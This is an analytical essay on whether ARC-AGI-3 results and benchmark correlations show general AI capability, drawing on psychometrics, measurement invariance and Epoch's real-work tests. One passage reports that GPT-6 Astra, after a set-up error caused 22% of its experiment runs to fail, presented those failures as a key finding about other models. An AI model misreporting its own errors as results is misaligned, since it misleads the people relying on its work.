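ARC Prize has good reason to call its games new, because it keeps most of them hidden and the hidden games use mechanics that seldom appear in the public ones. The main doubt is whether a model practised on many similar games in training. A check OpenAI made in another field suggests how much such familiarity can matter. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because these flaws might have been in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

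Some new games are very similar to older ones. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years.

It is hard to finish a hidden game without learning some of its rules, so success is fairly good evidence of learning. The score is a less reliable measure of how much a solver has learned. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics. When it lost, it had usually failed to combine what it knew into a plan. The model was therefore already fairly good at finding rules, even though it scored 7.8%.

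The learning is also limited. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a narrow scope, with fixed mechanics and definite goals. A person can often learn one in 15 minutes, and the screen shows when each level is complete. A high score directly supports the claim that a solver can learn a small set of fixed rules in one sitting. Extending that claim to general ability relies on correlations between abilities.

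### The general factor in people

Since Spearman proposed the general factor *g* in 1904, researchers have confirmed the positive correlations behind it in many populations and with many sets of mental tests, according to Krakauer's review *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

A common way to extract the factor is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this component accounts for the following share of the variation:

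share = (1 + (K − 1)·r) / K

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 46%, which is within the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical of human studies. If the ten tests were unrelated, the share would be 10%.

Krakauer cites evidence that the factor also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. When psychologists extract it from independently designed sets of tests, the results correlate at more than 0.95, so the factor does not depend much on any one set.

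Series and matrix tests usually have high loadings, meaning they correlate strongly with the general factor, *g*. This is why psychologists often use Raven's matrices as a quick measure of *g*. But even when two tests have high loadings, a person's scores on them can differ a lot. If each test has a loading of 0.7 and they share nothing but *g*, they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Someone at the 84th percentile on the first test would then be at about the 69th on the second, on average.

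ARC resembles these tests, so it probably has a high loading too. The large human studies did not check this, because LeGris and colleagues and ARC Prize together tested more than 2,600 people without also giving them a standard set of mental tests. An extra half hour of testing for each participant in the ARC-AGI-2 study would have produced a reasonable estimate of the loading.

Psychologists disagree about why the tests correlate. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with the speed or efficiency of the brain. A rival explanation is that each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Another is that developing one ability helps develop others, as when a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier. If either of the last two explanations is right, *g* is a summary of many abilities rather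 than their single cause. Krakauer calls the summary "psychometric *g*" and the supposed cause "psychological *g*".

Much of what makes people generally capable doesn't show up in these correlations. Nearly everyone who can solve a grid puzzle can also hold a conversation, remember what happened that morning and find the way home. These abilities vary too little among healthy adults to correlate strongly with anything. Anyone who infers them from a person's puzzle score is relying on the fact that the solver is human.

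### Why the link may not carry over

Because of how human bodies grow, tall people tend to have long arms, so a tailor can make a fair guess at sleeve length from height. The tailor's rule doesn't work for robots, because a builder can attach arms of any length to a body of any height.

Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, makes the same point about mental abilities. Psychologists may group two quite different abilities together just because they are correlated in humans. He gives examples of machines doing one task well long before a seemingly similar one. Computers played chess better than any person by the late 1990s, but took about 20 more years to reach that level at Go. When he was writing, robots had been cleaning floors in homes for years, but none could properly clear a table full of objects.

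Psychologists face a milder form of this problem when they compare groups of people, and they deal with it through measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups if people with the same underlying ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the usual model, a score x depends on the ability η like this:

x = τ + λ·η + ε

Here τ is the score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is random error. A fair comparison requires τ and λ to be the same in both groups.

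Suppose that people's scores follow 50 + 15η, where η = 0 is average ability. A machine that has practised the format might follow 80 + 5η, because practice raises the starting point, τ, and leaves less room for ability to raise the score. If a person and the machine both score 80, the person's ability is 2 and the machine's is 0. A harness that discards a model's memory lowers τ, so the score understates the model's ability.

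Checking for invariance would require many people and many machines to take the same tests. Even then, the model assumes that one ability η exists in both groups. Several researchers have looked in benchmark scores for evidence that machines have anything like it.

### A general factor in AI benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The group uses this pattern to justify its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes how one dimension dominates the 39 benchmarks then in the index.

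Other studies have also found that a general factor accounts for most of the variation between language models. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that it accounted for 66%, compared with 40–50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks.

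Epoch AI points out that models from different years differ on almost everything, which inflates these correlations. The higher figures for machines therefore don't establish that they have a stronger general factor than people. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills, so that scores from the same year don't correlate. If the average on both rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 around each year's average, the correlation over all three years is about 0.91. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with reading ability in a sample of children aged six to sixteen, because both increase with age.

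Krakauer allowed for this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The general factor then explained 77% of the variation in his five benchmarks, so the trend did not fully account for it. But the models were not independent of one another in the way people in a sample are. Companies train them on overlapping data, build each one to improve on the last, and work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

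Krakauer also looked for more specialised abilities by removing the general factor. The remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign of groups of abilities that the general factor had hidden. The average is weak evidence for that. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight, so removing the factor is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. The five remainders then add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to be close to −1/4 whatever the data. The two pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with programming.

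He also suggests that the general factor has weakened since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Its share fell from 92% to 64% on four benchmarks, but the second figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

A harder problem for the argument is that most of the benchmarks are alike, consisting of written problems with answers that are easy to check. Ilić and Gignac thought this similarity had probably inflated their factor somewhat. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence because that would require success on both verbal and spatial tests, and preferred "achievement" because the benchmarks mostly reflected what models had learned. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its strong factor as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which measure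 the same thing.

The argument also requires ARC scores in particular to correlate with ability on other tasks. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra is a convenient test because ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so much between the two models. The figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, except GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness, which comes from ARC Prize.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
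|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The leap on ARC-AGI-3 came with large gains in some fields and almost none in others. The index in the last row, which combines several benchmarks, hardly changed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's index rose more clearly, from 162 to 166. In the separate scores Lee calculated for each field, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

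Two models are too few to calculate a correlation, and faulty questions may limit scores on some of these benchmarks. But if ARC-AGI-3 mainly measured a general ability that all the benchmarks share, a rise of 55 percentage points on it should have come with gains on more of the others.

### An open problem solved, and 7.8% on the games

A test has construct validity if its scores measure the ability they are supposed to measure. One check is whether the scores predict what happens outside the test. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. Two mismatches from 2026 suggest how large the difference can be.

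In July, OpenAI said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines that stays connected when any single line is removed has a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. For a network made of a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are such a set, because each edge belongs to two faces.

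This combination would be extraordinary in a person, since anyone who could settle such a problem could surely learn a small puzzle game. The case doesn't directly refute the argument, which is that success on ARC implies ability elsewhere, not the reverse. But it does show that abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines.

The harness explains a good part of the mismatch. OpenAI estimates that, after it changed two memory settings, the model came within about ten points of the average human tester on the public games. Some mismatch remains, because a mathematician of that calibre would presumably do much better than the average tester.

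The two results also measure different things, since the proof is a single best result and the ARC score is an average over all the games. If a model has a 1% chance of solving an open problem on any attempt, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts suit mathematics because a wrong proof does no harm once someone has found the error, whereas every wasted move in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score. OpenAI reports the success without saying how many problems the model tried, so it is hard to say how typical that success was.

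### Full marks on the games, 65% at the office

The second mismatch is a more direct challenge, because this time the model had succeeded on ARC. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Asked whether AI could do the jobs, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

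A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. A single capability scale therefore left out much of what mattered in this work.

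One of the errors that Hong and colleagues describe would be hard to make in an ARC game. While running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In ARC-AGI-3, whatever appears on the screen is true of the game, but a researcher also has to consider whether an odd result comes from a mistake in the set-up.

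The grading makes the gap look larger in some ways, because Epoch holds the model to the standard of people it hired for these jobs, while the ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from members of the public. Most of them would probably fail Epoch's tasks too, at least without training. The result is good evidence that a model can saturate ARC-AGI-3 and still be unable to do skilled office work unaided, but it isn't evidence that the model is less capable than an ordinary person.

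Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and removing it lowers the models' average score. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model completed 65% of the tasks, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that misses a third of the requirements.

A better comparison would be to give the same tasks and background material to capable people who had never worked at Epoch. Graders would mark all the work without knowing who or what produced it. If the outsiders also scored around 65%, much of the shortfall would reflect unfamiliarity with Epoch's standards. If they scored 90%, the models would be missing something that ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

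These cases fit a general warning from the ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers. An average score over an arbitrary set of tasks is useful if the conditions of use match those of the test, but people use general-purpose models for so many things that the two no longer match.

### Rival standards for generality

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they apply different standards. When reporters asked Brockman about the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model". OpenAI's announcement claims more narrowly that GPT-6 Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model had effectively reached human parity, but only "on the benchmark".

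Epoch's results do not settle whether a model is general by ARC Prize's criterion either, which is learning any skill as efficiently as people do. The employees presumably needed months of practice and feedback to reach the required standard, and a fair test of learning would give a model comparable practice and feedback. ARC-AGI-3 does test learning, but only of skills that take minutes to acquire.

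Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, wrote on the day of the release that success on ARC was not proof of AGI. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and the best performance in fields where answers are easy to verify. Epoch's October test supported this on a small scale. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Marcus made his prediction seven weeks before the test, so it deserves more credit than an explanation after the fact.

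Mollick (2026) takes an intermediate position in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. His standard requires a system to match most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks they do on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there and calls it "Jagged AGI", because its abilities still fall well below human level in places. By this standard, ARC is one task among many, and Epoch's results are more relevant.

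Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI in 2025 that avoids most of the argument from correlations. As Krakauer summarises it, an AGI would match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists use to sort human abilities into broad groups. Hernández-Orallo lists ten groups, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, long-term storage, and visual and auditory processing. Testing each group separately removes the need to assume that a machine that reasons well also remembers well. If all ten counted equally, full marks for fluid intelligence would contribute 10% of the total.

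This is a clear improvement on using one kind of puzzle to represent every ability. But it still represents each group with a small sample of tasks, and the groups come from correlations among people. A test designed for people may also miss weaknesses that people don't have. For example, GPT-4's scores on digit matrices fell sharply when the missing entry moved to a different cell, and someone designing a test for people would have had little reason to check for that.

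Hernández-Orallo prefers to treat two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This gives him a list of 14 abilities, including understanding other minds and judging one's own chances of success. GPT-6 Astra lacked something close to the second of these when it treated its own error as a discovery. A machine that passed tests of all 14 would have a much better claim to generality than one that passed ARC, but the tests would have to measure each ability equally well in people and machines, which is the problem of measurement invariance again.

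### Can anyone miss a moving target?

ARC Prize says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. When machines close the gap on one version, ARC Prize designs another. Alberto asked how many more versions there could be, and whether anyone could speak of AGI while designers could still produce a version that was easy for people and impossible for AI. He thought AGI requires success on every version, and perhaps more.

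Critics can object that such a target makes the claim of a remaining gap impossible to refute. If every pass leads to a new test, the organisation could always report a gap, no matter what machines can do.

The reply is that the definition of AGI stays the same when the tests change. If AGI means being able to learn anything a person can, each version of a test looks for something people can learn and machines cannot, and machines can pass any particular version. The claim that a gap remains would fail once designers could no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn easily and machines do not. Replacing a saturated test is also sensible, because its scores no longer separate good systems from better ones.

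This is a fair answer in principle, but it needs a stopping rule. Without one, defenders of the gap can always say that a failed search wasn't thorough enough. ARC Prize could commit in advance to dropping the claim if, say, a year's work by its studio produced no game that half of ordinary players finished and the best model failed. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage took a simpler approach at the end of 2024 and bet on ten fixed tasks. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them.

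ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself better and then uses the improvement to make further ones. Hardly anyone who came to the San Francisco testing centre could improve an AI system, so a model's failure on such a test would be little evidence of a gap between machines and ordinary people. Open-ended innovation could still be a fair target if the tasks are ones that ordinary people can do, such as finding a new use for a tool.

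### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A reader commenting on Alberto's article argued that ARC can refute a claim of human-level intelligence but never prove it, so even a score of 100% would be irrelevant. The first part of this argument is reasonable, since one clear failure refutes the claim that a machine can learn whatever people can, but success on ARC doesn't show that it can learn anything else.

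In practice, a failure is seldom that clear. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% looked like a serious inability to learn, but the harness caused much of the trouble. A low score is weak evidence of inability unless there is good evidence that the test gave the machine a fair chance.

It also can't be right that a pass is irrelevant. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is generally capable. A generally capable model would pass 95% of the time, and a narrower one would pass half the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the 20% to about 2%, and a pass raises it to

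0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

The original 20% is an average of these two results, weighted by how likely each is, so if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it.

With these numbers, failing is much stronger evidence than passing, but a poor harness weakens that evidence. If the harness made even generally capable models fail 40% of the time, and narrower ones 70%, a failure would lower the probability that the model is generally capable only from 20% to 12.5%.

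How strongly a pass supports a claim of general ability depends mostly on how often a narrow system could also pass. When Chollet published ARC in 2019, a narrow system seemed unlikely to do so. In the 2026 competition, a system built for ARC-AGI-2 scored higher than every average from the human study. If reaching a human baseline were enough to show general ability, this system would count as generally capable even if it could only solve grid puzzles.

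The number and kind of tasks also limit what a perfect score can show. Suppose the 55 semi-private games were a random sample of all the games that ARC Prize's studio might produce. A model that finished all 55 could still fail about 5% of the rest, because a model with that failure rate would finish all 55 about 6% of the time. The calculation puts no limit on the failure rate for games from another studio or for tasks that are not games.

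A pass would be stronger evidence of general capability if narrow systems seldom passed the test. If their chance of passing in the example were 5% instead of 50%, a pass would raise the probability of general capability from 20% to about 83%. Narrow systems would be less likely to pass a test in a format their developers had not seen than another set of games in a familiar format, especially if the new test covered several unrelated kinds of learning.
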